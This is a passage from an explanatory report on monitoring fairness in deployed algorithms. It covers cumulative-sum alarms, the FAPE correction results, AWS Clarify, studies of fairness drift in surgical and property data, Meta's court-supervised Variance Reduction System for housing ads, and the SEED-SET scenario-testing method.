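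A release gate is also a component-level test. The hiring office's shortlisting tool would pass because its gap is exactly 0.05, even though the whole process from application to interview fails the four-fifths rule.

### Adding up small excesses

A weekly limit after release creates a dilemma. If it is strict, random variation will often trigger it, and if it is lenient, a small but lasting disparity may never trigger it. The cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954, reduces this problem by carrying each week's excess over to the next. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) adapts it to machine-learning models in use. The general formula is:

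$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \text{target} - \text{allowance})$$

Here $x(t)$ is the disparity in week $t$, the target is the level the office accepts, and the allowance is a margin for harmless variation. The sum $S$ starts at zero. It grows when the weekly disparity is above the target plus the allowance, and shrinks when the disparity is below that level. Because the sum cannot go below zero, low disparity in the spring does not offset high disparity in the autumn.

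Suppose the target is 0.05, the allowance is 0.01, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 0.05. A steady disparity of 0.07 adds 0.01 a week:

| Week | Disparity | Cumulative sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | No |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Yes |

An alarm with a single-week limit of 0.08 would never sound if the disparity stayed below that level. It would sound after one week at 0.09, even if the disparity fell to 0.03 the next week. The cumulative sum would rise to 0.03 in the first week and return to zero in the second.

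The drawback is that five weeks of applicants go through the process before the alarm in week six. With an alarm level of 0.10, it would come in week eleven. A steady disparity of 0.06 would never trigger the alarm. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a version that adjusts its own alarm level, where the delay grows at most in proportion to the level.

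Real weekly figures also vary at random, and the usual metric makes this worse by counting a gap in either direction as positive. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) calculate that a model with no true gap, which gives positive results to half of each group, will still show an average gap of about two percentage points when 500 people are sampled from one group and 2,000 from the other. For a tool that shortlists half of 100 weekly applicants from each group, the average would be about 5.6 points. In roughly one week in ten, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.11, enough to trigger the alarm in the example immediately.

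The office can partly fix this by always subtracting group B's rate from group A's, so that random gaps in opposite directions cancel out, and by keeping a separate sum for each direction. With so few applicants, the office would still need a much higher alarm level.

### FAPE's corrections and its monitor

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, combines a cumulative-sum monitor with an automatic fairness correction in a framework called Fairness Auditing for Production Environments (FAPE). The correction sets a separate cutoff score for each group to equalise either the groups' rates of positive predictions or their error rates. Narla tested FAPE in eight evaluations with up to three kinds of model. The table shows the demographic parity difference before and after the correction for positive prediction rates.

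| Evaluation and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, criminal justice, by race | 0.545 to 0.714 | 0.568 to 0.714 | 0.857 to 0.571 |
| Folktables, income, by race | 0.301 to 0.348 | 0.290 to 0.193 | 0.302 to 0.373 |
| Law School, bar exam, by race | 0.329 to 0.011 | Not tested | 0.351 to 0.030 |
| Lending Club, loan default, by income | 0.018 to 0.019 | Not tested | 0.024 to 0.018 |
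| Agricultural loans, default, by business type | 0.005 to 0.016 | Not tested | 0.009 to 0.031 |
| FairGround, bar exam, by race | 0.329 to 0.010 | 0.336 to 0.012 | 0.342 to 0.014 |
| MEPS, healthcare use, by race | 0.069 to 0.013 | 0.089 to 0.253 | 0.092 to 0.013 |
| Student performance in maths, by sex | 0.212 to 0.010 | 0.235 to 0.363 | 0.237 to 0.215 |

The correction narrowed the gap in 12 of the 21 cases and widened it in the other nine. It narrowed nine of the 14 gaps that started above 0.2 and widened three of the four that started below 0.05. The two bar exam evaluations use the same data, so there are only seven independent sources. Counting that data once changes the result for gaps above 0.2 from nine of 14 to six of 11 or seven of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept.

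Most of the apparent harm comes from how Narla measured it. The COMPAS test data includes seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the metric compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small those groups are. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction narrowed the gap for all six COMPAS and Folktables models. The two random forest failures, in MEPS and Student, disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs on records the model had not been trained on. The remaining increases are in the agricultural loans, where a negligible gap roughly tripled, and in one Lending Club model, where the increase was tiny.

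In the more worrying Lending Club result, the correction improved the fairness metric in the table, but a lender that used the corrected predictions would refuse far more poor borrowers. Before the correction, the gradient boosting model predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers overall, but 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults comes from a general change in how the procedure chose cutoffs, which Narla did not test separately.

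Corrections aimed at equal error rates also had mixed results. For agricultural loans, the gradient boosting model's error-rate gap grew from 0.073 to 0.177.

Narla then tested the monitor on simulated drift, with a target of 0.10, an allowance of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10. The simulation gradually moved each corrected model 60% of the way back to its original disparity. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps because the correction had never brought their disparity below 0.10. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps and never flagged the other seven.

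This does not show that the monitor is better than a simpler check. The nine models already failed the 0.10 limit on the day of deployment, so a single test would have found them. In the simulated drift, the sum starts to grow only after the disparity passes 0.11, so a plain limit of 0.10 would have raised an alarm earlier. It would also have caught a Student model that the monitor missed, whose disparity peaked near 0.13. A cumulative sum should produce fewer false alarms than a strict limit, but Narla did not compare the two on noisy data.

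Results from other simulations differ on how well such monitors work. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays after its researchers added more cases from groups for which the model worked badly. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a monitor on synthetic patient data and counted 27 false alarms and eight missed changes at their main alarm level. Seven of the eight misses occurred in randomly generated patient groups that had no false alarms. The same alarm level was therefore too sensitive for one population and not sensitive enough for another, so a hospital could not safely copy its setting from elsewhere.

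### Amazon's check of separate windows

SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is a commercial alternative. It divides live decisions into time windows, for example of two days, and examines each window separately. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions should stay between −0.1 and 0.1. Clarify calculates a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true difference, and raises an alert only if the whole interval is outside the permitted range.

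This rule avoids many false alarms but needs a lot of data. Suppose that in one window the tool shortlists 25 of 50 applicants from group A and 15 of 50 from group B. The difference is 0.20 and the impact ratio is 0.60, but Clarify raises no alert because the 95% interval for the difference, about 0.01 to 0.39, overlaps the permitted range. With 1,000 applicants from each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.24 and Clarify would raise an alert. Clarify does not carry anything over between windows, so an employer with few applicants might see the same gap all year without an alert. A cumulative sum would add up the evidence across windows.

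Clarify has been closed to new customers since 30 July 2026, and AWS plans no new features, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. The notice advises customers to calculate the metrics with their own code. Model Monitor, the service that scheduled these checks, is also closed to new customers. Its suggested replacements have default alarm levels for accuracy (0.80) and for drift in the inputs, but AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* tells users to define their own fairness thresholds. One replacement raises a drift alert when more than 30% of the inputs have drifted, and another when more than 5% have.

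### Fairness drift in hospital records and house prices

The best long-term evidence that a model's fairness drifts comes from surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever its predicted risks no longer matched actual results across all patients.

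The study was retrospective, and the hospitals did not use these models to treat anyone, so the predictions did not affect doctors' decisions. It measures how the models' fairness would have changed over ten years in a real population.

All three original models were more accurate for women than for men at the start, by 9 to 12.5 percentage points, and the gap then widened. Updating the models returned the gap to near its original size for readmission, reduced the increase for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

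Some gaps narrowed because results worsened for one group. The pneumonia model's risk estimates became less reliable for men but stayed stable for women. Updates then improved the estimates more for men than for women, and the gap returned. A monitor that tracked only the gap would have misreported both changes, showing the first as an improvement and the second as a decline, so it should also report each group's results separately.

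Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. Only 9% of the operations were on women, so the quarterly figures for women are less certain. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that retraining will fix unfairness.

Fairness can also drift without any change in the system's outputs. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property valuations in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessed value of a home determines its owner's tax bill. In the southern suburbs in 2017, if one home was worth half as much as another, its assessment was typically about 38% higher relative to its market price. Before the next reassessment in 2020, that gap had fallen to about 30%, although the county had not changed any valuations. Cheaper homes had gained value faster, which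 brought their prices closer to their inflated assessments.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a classifier's demographic parity can also drift when outcome rates change, even if the model stays the same. In the hiring office, the tool shortlists 80% of suitable people and 30% of unsuitable people from group B. If the number of suitable people in that group falls from 30 to 20 in every 100 applicants, the tool will shortlist 40 of every 100 instead of 45. The gap with group A doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, while the error rates stay the same. An alarm would correctly report the change, but an engineer would find no fault in the software.

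Liu concludes that audits should happen when the market moves instead of on a fixed schedule. An employer could similarly retest fairness when its applicant pool changes, for example after advertising in a new region. The KS statistic would work better as a trigger for this retest than for immediate retraining, because it detects a change in the applicants but does not measure whether the tool treats them fairly.

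### Late outcomes and missing group data

Error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known, which took 30 days in the surgical study. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of loans, where a lender may learn only much later who has defaulted. *FairMon* (2026), a tool that tracks requirements such as equal error rates over time, avoids this delay in its demonstration by using COMPAS data, which already includes the outcomes. A live monitor of predictions about reoffending within two years would lag by at least two years. An employer could monitor a hiring tool's selection rates every week and, perhaps a year later, compare its predictions with the job performance of the people hired.

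Data on which groups people belong to can also arrive late or not at all, and data protection law may prevent an organisation from collecting it. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied the records of more than five million patients at over 1,000 US medical practices. Practices recorded many patients' race only after repeated visits, and the delays differed between groups. When the researchers recalculated health outcomes using only the information available at the time, errors of ten percentage points or more were not uncommon for individual practices. Estimating race from names and addresses did not significantly reduce the errors.

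Missing race data is a particular problem for an alarm because the most recent weeks have the least complete data. A change in who has reported their race can look like a change in fairness. The monitor should also track the share of missing records in each period and recalculate earlier periods as the data arrives.

### False alarms and false reassurance

An organisation that monitors many metrics will get false alarms even if each test is reliable. Suppose it tests 20 metrics every week at the 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, it will get an average of one false alarm a week, or about 52 a year. If the tests are independent, about 64% of weeks will have at least one. Twenty is a realistic number, since a full New York City bias audit contains 23 impact ratios.

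A stricter significance level of 0.25% for each test would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 weeks. But a disparity would then have to be about one and a half times as large to count as significant, so the office would miss more real problems. It could instead choose in advance one or two metrics that trigger a response, and use the others to investigate the cause.

After a genuine alarm, someone has to check whether the repair worked, and that check can also be wrong. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits that compared an updated model with its original version on the same people. With one standard method of calculating uncertainty, 78 audits reached a correct conclusion, three reached a wrong one and the rest were inconclusive. Another standard method, applied to the same data, produced 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. Thirteen of the 43 wrongly found that the update had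 reduced the disparity. In one audit, the estimated disparity fell by 1.9 percentage points when the true disparity had grown by 2.1.

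## Meta's housing ads: a fairness metric checked every four months under court supervision

Most of the monitors for hospitals and lenders ran on simulated or historical data, but in January 2023 Meta began running one on live decisions. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures who sees a housing ad on Facebook or Instagram while the ad runs. If that audience differs from the one the advertiser chose, the system changes the ad's bids. A settlement with the US government set numerical targets for the system, a review every four months and a procedure for missed targets, a combination that neither New York's law nor the EU's provides.

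Meta met the targets in every published review. An outside experiment in 2025 confirmed that the system makes audiences more balanced, but found that ads reached about 10% fewer people for the same money. The published reviews stop at August 2024, and court supervision was due to end in June 2026.

### From a complaint about targeting to a rule about delivery

The case began in August 2018, when an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development complained that Facebook's handling of housing ads violated the Fair Housing Act. The complaint concerned both targeting, which is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, and delivery, which is the platform's choice of which of those people see it.

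Meta restricted the targeting options for housing ads in 2019, under an earlier settlement with civil rights groups. Ads could still reach a skewed audience, because an algorithm that shows each ad to the people most likely to click on it can select unevenly from a neutral target group. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which demographic groups see an ad, even when advertisers cannot target by sex, age or postcode.

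The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled at the same time. In the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and build a system that would reduce differences by sex and estimated race. The penalty was the legal maximum but trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the new system was the settlement's main practical benefit. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

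### How the system changes a bid

Whenever someone opens Facebook, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bids for them.

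In an invented example, an advertiser bids 4 to show men and women an ad for a flat, and the ad has a quality score of 0.02. Meta predicts a 3% chance that a certain woman will click and a 2% chance that a certain man will. The ad scores 0.14 for her and 0.10 for him. If the best rival ad scores 0.12 in both auctions, she sees the ad for the flat and he does not.

VRS multiplies the bid by a number the advertiser never sees. If it multiplies the bid by 1.5 for the man, the ad's score rises to 0.14 and he sees the ad too. If it instead multiplies the bid by 0.75 for the woman, the score falls to 0.11 and neither of them sees it. Both changes make the audience more balanced, but only the first improves anyone's chance of finding a home.

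The part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the ad's audience, but not the person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the imbalance.

### Variance, and what a limit of 10% allows

The settlement's metric compares two distributions. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw this ad. For each group $g$, let $e_g$ be its share of the impressions (ad displays) that the eligible audience received from all advertisers, and $a_g$ its share of this ad's impressions. Then:

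$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_g |e_g - a_g|$$

This is not what statisticians normally call variance. It is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two distributions to match. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible impressions, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.50-0.40| + |0.50-0.60|) = 0.10,$$

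or 10%. For race, the sum has four terms: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

The settlement sets variance limits of 10% and 5%. In this example, a 10% variance means that men receive 0.8 times their share and women 1.2 times theirs, which is an impact ratio of 0.67. The ad would meet the 10% limit but fail the four-fifths rule. The 5% limit is much closer to that rule, because with two groups of equal size, shares of 45% and 55% give a ratio of 0.82.

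The metric is even more lenient towards small groups. If Black users account for 10% of eligible impressions and an ad is never shown to any of them, the variance can be exactly 10%, which is within the limit. That share is realistic, because African Americans made up 9.97% of users in the artificial data that Meta's reviewer built for its tests. A report that an ad is "within 10%" therefore does not rule out complete exclusion of a group this size, although the tighter 5% limit would detect it. Nothing suggests that Meta's system produces such extreme results.

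The baseline also depends on how much time people spend on the platform. If a target group contains equal numbers of men and women, but the women see twice as many ads, the eligible shares are 33% for men and 67% for women. An ad that women see twice as often as men then has a variance of zero.

### Coverage targets and results

The settlement required Meta to keep a set percentage of its housing ads, rather than all of them, within each limit in every four-month period. This percentage is called coverage. In a joint letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) and Meta set coverage targets that rose in three stages during 2023. For race at the 10% limit, in ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the target was 72.2% by April, 76.1% by August and 81.0% by December. It then stayed at 81.0% until the settlement ended, and the letter gives no reason why that was enough.

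Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed the results. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers September to December 2023, the first period under the full targets. Reports with the same title from June 2024 (Guidehouse) and October 2024 (Guidehouse) cover the next eight months. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority of housing ads:

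| Metric and limit | Required | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–April 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the separate, lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. The results for race improved even after the targets stopped rising, which suggests that Meta was doing more than the minimum. Still, in late 2023 about 18% of the larger ads had a racial variance above 10%. Coverage does not measure how far above 10% those ads were, since an ad at 11% and an ad at 40% both count as one failure.

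The response to a missed target was slow. After missing a target in one period, Meta had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. The settlement's provision on missed targets allowed the parties to start formal dispute resolution only after two misses in a row, or eight months. The government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. A housing ad may run for only a few weeks, so many people could have missed ads before a judge heard about the problem. The automatic changes to bids provided the daily protection, and the reviews were mainly a check that those changes were working.

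### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse received totals for each ad, recalculated the variance and coverage, and got the same results as Meta. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse had no data on individual users or impressions, so it could not check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly or assigned them to the right groups.

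To test those earlier steps, Guidehouse invented a million users and 1,000 housing ads and had Meta process them. Meta's results closely matched Guidehouse's, so Meta's method appears to work as described. But a test on invented data cannot reveal errors that occur only in Meta's real data.

#### Race inferred from surname and postcode

Meta does not store its users' race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to calculate the probability that a person with a given surname and postcode belongs to each racial group. Meta counts the person as a member of a group if the probability for that group exceeds 50%.

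Guidehouse tested the effect of this cutoff on artificial data. Raising it to 60% increased coverage for race from 77.9% to 79.0% at the 10% limit, in ads with more than 1,000 impressions and without privacy noise. That 1.1-point gain is almost as large as the 1.3-point margin by which Meta met its real target in late 2023. Meta used the less favourable of the two cutoffs, so there is no sign that it chose the cutoff to pass.

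Errors in the estimates are a bigger concern, because they can hide real differences. Suppose Black and white users each account for half of the eligible impressions, but Black users receive 60% of an ad's impressions. The true variance is 10%. If the method recognises 70% of Black users and wrongly counts 10% of white users as Black, it will estimate Black shares of 40% and 46%, a variance of 6%. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta applied BISG in the standard way, but that doesn't show how often BISG correctly classifies Facebook's users.

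#### Privacy noise

Meta also uses differential privacy, adding random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. Guidehouse had Meta process the same artificial ads 30 times. For the ad most affected, the variance ranged from 1.56% to 10.79% on identical impressions, so the same ad could meet both limits in one run and fail both in another.

The noise has much less effect on the overall result. It lowered average coverage at the 10% limit from 77.9% to 77.4%, because random errors tend to make two similar distributions look more different. Noise can also raise coverage, for example if many ads are just above a limit, but Guidehouse found more ads just below the limits than just above. Coverage is therefore reasonably reliable across thousands of ads, but a landlord or tenant could not rely on the figure for one ad.

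#### An alarm that did not sound

Meta estimates the eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users per ad. Its software was supposed to raise an alarm if more than 1% of requests in 24 hours returned fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 10% of samples fell below that three-quarters threshold, but no alarm was raised. Meta discovered the fault only while following up on Guidehouse's tests on artificial data. It introduced new sampling software on 16 January 2024.

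Guidehouse concluded that the fault did not affect compliance. It counted every ad with a sample of 385 users or fewer as a failure, extended the result to the whole four months, and found that coverage for race could have been overstated by at most 0.10 points. The cutoff of 385 is too generous, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is normal for an opinion poll but too imprecise to judge whether an ad's variance is below 5%. The conclusion is probably still right, because small samples, like privacy noise, usually make the variance look larger. The fault may even have made Meta's results look slightly worse than they were.

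Other gaps were smaller. Meta left out impressions for people whose sex or postcode it did not know, and in early 2024 it omitted some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as job or credit ads. Guidehouse estimated the effects and found that Meta would still have met its targets.

### An outside test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues, from Princeton University and the University of Southern California, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

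Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that they could infer it from location. They tested six ads for race and for sex on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs.

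| | Without VRS | With VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Racial variance above 10% | 18 of 18 ads | 0 of 18 ads |
| Racial variance below 5% | 0 of 18 ads | 15 of 18 ads |
| People reached, average change | | −9.82% |
| Cost per 1,000 people reached, average change | | +12.02% |

The system made little difference to the balance between men and women, since the variance for sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without it.

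The results for race are less conclusive than they look. Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS. Ads with similar audiences will all be close to their own average. The experiment therefore shows that the system gave very different ads, such as those for golf and the hair product, a similar racial mix, but not that this mix matched the eligible shares. Still, a system designed to match a baseline is unlikely to consistently match something else, so the test is good evidence that VRS does roughly what Meta promised.

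The last two rows of the table are largely the same finding, because each ad had a fixed budget. Reaching 9.8% fewer people for the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%. The two ads in each pair also ran on different audiences, so that they would not bid against each other, and may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating the test on three audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it. A one-day campaign may also be a poor guide to longer ones, because the system needs a few hours to start working.

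The hair product ad has the most detailed results. Without VRS, it went disproportionately to Black users. The table shows how many more or fewer people it reached with the system on:

| Pair | Black users | White users | | Pair | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | −113 | +165 | | Sex 1 | −78 | −13 |
| Race 2 | −268 | −36 | | Sex 2 | −202 | −126 |
| Race 3 | −221 | +41 | | Sex 3 | −121 | −2 |

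These numbers come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original miscalculated the results for men.

### Three objections to the targets

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

They first object that the metric counts impressions rather than people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. No real campaign would look like this, but showing an ad repeatedly to the same people could account for part of a good result. They recommend calculating variance from the number of different people reached, which seems an easy improvement because Meta already gives advertisers that number.

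The second objection is that coverage counts an ad with a million impressions the same as one with just over a thousand. To see how much this could matter, the researchers analysed nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions. If Meta had to keep 81% of those ads within the limit and left out the largest 19%, the excluded ads would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if it left out ads at random.

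This calculation describes a loophole, but the paper has no evidence that Meta used it. Large ads also give the system more time and data to correct an imbalance, so they may be more balanced than small ones. In Guidehouse's figures for late 2023, coverage for race was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, but that is weak evidence about ads with a million impressions. Guidehouse had the impression counts for every ad, so it could have settled the question by reporting coverage separately for several ad sizes, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

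The third objection is levelling down, which means making the groups equal by leaving the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The researchers report that both groups lost in four of the six pairs for the hair product. That overstates the evidence a little, because in two of those four the less-served group lost only 2 and 13 people, which could easily be chance. For race, the system did help the less-served group. White users gained 170 people in total across the three pairs, while Black users lost 602, or about three and a half for each person gained.

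Whether that is acceptable depends on the ad. Few people would mind if fewer Black women saw an ad for a hair product. The same result would be hard to defend if the ad were for affordable flats and the better-served group needed them more. The settlement sets no limit on lost reach, and Guidehouse received no data on costs, so the reviews every four months could not have detected the problem.

### A weaker effect on job and credit ads

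The settlement covers only housing. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, writes in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023 and planned to use it for housing and job ads in Canada by the end of that month. The extension was voluntary, and these ads have no agreed targets.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label. Black users received 60–65% of its impressions with no label, 55–60% as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% as a housing ad. The variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit versions. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but the results were consistent and suggest that Meta applied the system much less strongly where no court was checking. An employer who read that VRS now covers job ads would probably expect the same protection that housing ads get.

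Education ads are outside the settlement too. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, DC. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the group alleges that Meta disproportionately steered for-profit college ads to Black users and ads for public and non-profit colleges to white users.

### Splitting the budget between groups

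Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method to find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

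This is strong evidence that VRS is not the most efficient way to balance an audience, but weaker evidence that Meta could simply replace it. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Advertisers also rarely know the race of the people they want to reach, and the settlement prohibits targeting options that describe race.

Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budgets itself, using the racial estimates it already makes for VRS. But Meta uses those estimates only for totals, as the settlement describes. Running a separate campaign for each group would require Meta to assign every user to a race before showing an ad. Some users would reasonably object to that, even if it helped them see more housing ads. The researchers do not present budget-splitting as a final solution, and they also propose keeping VRS with an added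 rule that an ad's total impressions must not fall. This would avoid the privacy problem, but someone would have to pay for the extra impressions.

Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

### After the last published review

The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse. The last one covers May to August 2024, and Guidehouse updated it that December. The department last updated the case page on 21 January 2025 and its separate page on Meta's compliance on 24 January. Austin wrote in December 2023 that Meta would post future reports alongside his announcement, but he made no later updates.

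The settlement required reviews until 27 June 2026, so the published reports cover about 20 of the 42 months of supervision. Later reviews may well exist unpublished, because the settlement required Guidehouse to send its findings to the government and Meta but did not require anyone to publish them. Without those later findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement in 2024 continued.

There is also no public sign of an extension, or of a decision by Meta to keep or drop the system. If the settlement ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to run VRS under its terms, meet the targets or pay a reviewer. The government's promise not to bring a similar housing case ended the same day, although the government had permanently given up its claims from before the settlement. A new case seems unlikely for now. In June, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the guidelines behind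 the four-fifths rule. The opinion concerned employment, but it suggests the department has little interest in policing statistical differences between groups.

An outside researcher could still find out whether the system is running by repeating the three racial comparisons for the hair product, using six ads costing $120 in total. If the version labelled as housing again goes mostly to Black users, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

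## Choosing test scenarios from measured outcomes and people's judgements

Meta's settlement limited how unbalanced an ad's audience could be but didn't limit how many people the ad could lose, so nobody had to decide how much reach to give up for a balanced audience. SEED-SET, which Parashar and colleagues at MIT and the defence company Saab published in March 2026, is designed to learn such trade-offs from people's choices. One statistical model predicts the measurable outcomes of a test scenario, a second learns which outcomes a stakeholder prefers, and a selection rule uses both to choose the next test.

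In simulations, SEED-SET found up to twice as many high-scoring scenarios as competing methods. The evidence that those scenarios reflect people's ethical views is much weaker, because a language model made the judgements in place of human evaluators.

### Predicting outcomes from a few tests

The main example is an electricity grid. A planner decides where to install small local power sources, such as solar panels and batteries, and how much each may support the voltage. The larger of two test grids has 30 connection points, called buses, and 20 possible sites. A scenario is a list of 40 numbers, with a yes or no and a limit for each site. The yes-or-no choices alone allow more than a million combinations, too many to simulate.

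SEED-SET simulates the grid for each scenario it tests and records four outcomes. Voltage fairness is how even the voltage is across the grid, and cost covers installing and running the equipment. Priority is how well the design serves rural or neglected areas, and resilience is how well the grid keeps its voltage at a safe level when something goes wrong.

A Gaussian process then predicts the outcomes of scenarios that nobody has simulated. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar outcomes, and it gives each prediction a range of uncertainty. Suppose a design with four power sources cost 2.0 and a similar one with eight cost 4.0. The model might predict a cost of 3.0, give or take 0.2, for a design with six. The range would be much wider for a design with 20, which is unlike any tested so far. Simulating that design would narrow the range for it and others like it.

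The exact calculation slows as tests accumulate, because the work grows with the cube of their number, $n$. SEED-SET approximates it by summarising the tests with $m$ representative points, so the work grows with $nm^2$ instead. With 10,000 tests and 100 points, that is 10,000 times less work.

### Learning what a stakeholder prefers

Few people could say whether a grid design deserves a 6.2 or a 6.8 for ethics, but many could say which of two designs they prefer. SEED-SET therefore presents outcomes in pairs and asks for a choice. A second Gaussian process looks for a hidden score, $h$, that would explain the choices:

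$$P(\text{prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h(y_1)-h(y_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two sets of outcomes, and $\lambda$ describes how erratic the stakeholder's choices are. The standard normal cumulative distribution function, $\Phi$, converts the difference in scores into the probability that she chooses the first design. If the scores are equal, she is equally likely to choose either design. If the fraction in brackets is 1, she chooses the first design about 84% of the time, and if it is 2, about 98%. The model can therefore accommodate an occasional inconsistent answer.

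The second model takes only the four outcomes as input, not the 40 settings that produced them. This matches how people judge a grid, since a resident cares about her electricity supply and not about the equipment at site 14. It also makes learning easier, because the model relates preferences to four numbers instead of 40.

### The three terms of the selection rule

SEED-SET chooses its next tests by giving every candidate scenario $x$ a value:

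$$V(x) = I(g_x; y \mid \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, I(h_y; z \mid \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}[h_y] \,\big]$$

The first term is the information a test is expected to add to the first model, $g$, about the scenario's outcomes, $y$, given the data so far, $\mathcal{D}$. The second is the information a stakeholder's judgement, $z$, would add to the second model about her preferences. The third is the score she would probably give the outcomes. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the possibilities, which is necessary because the scenario has not yet been simulated.

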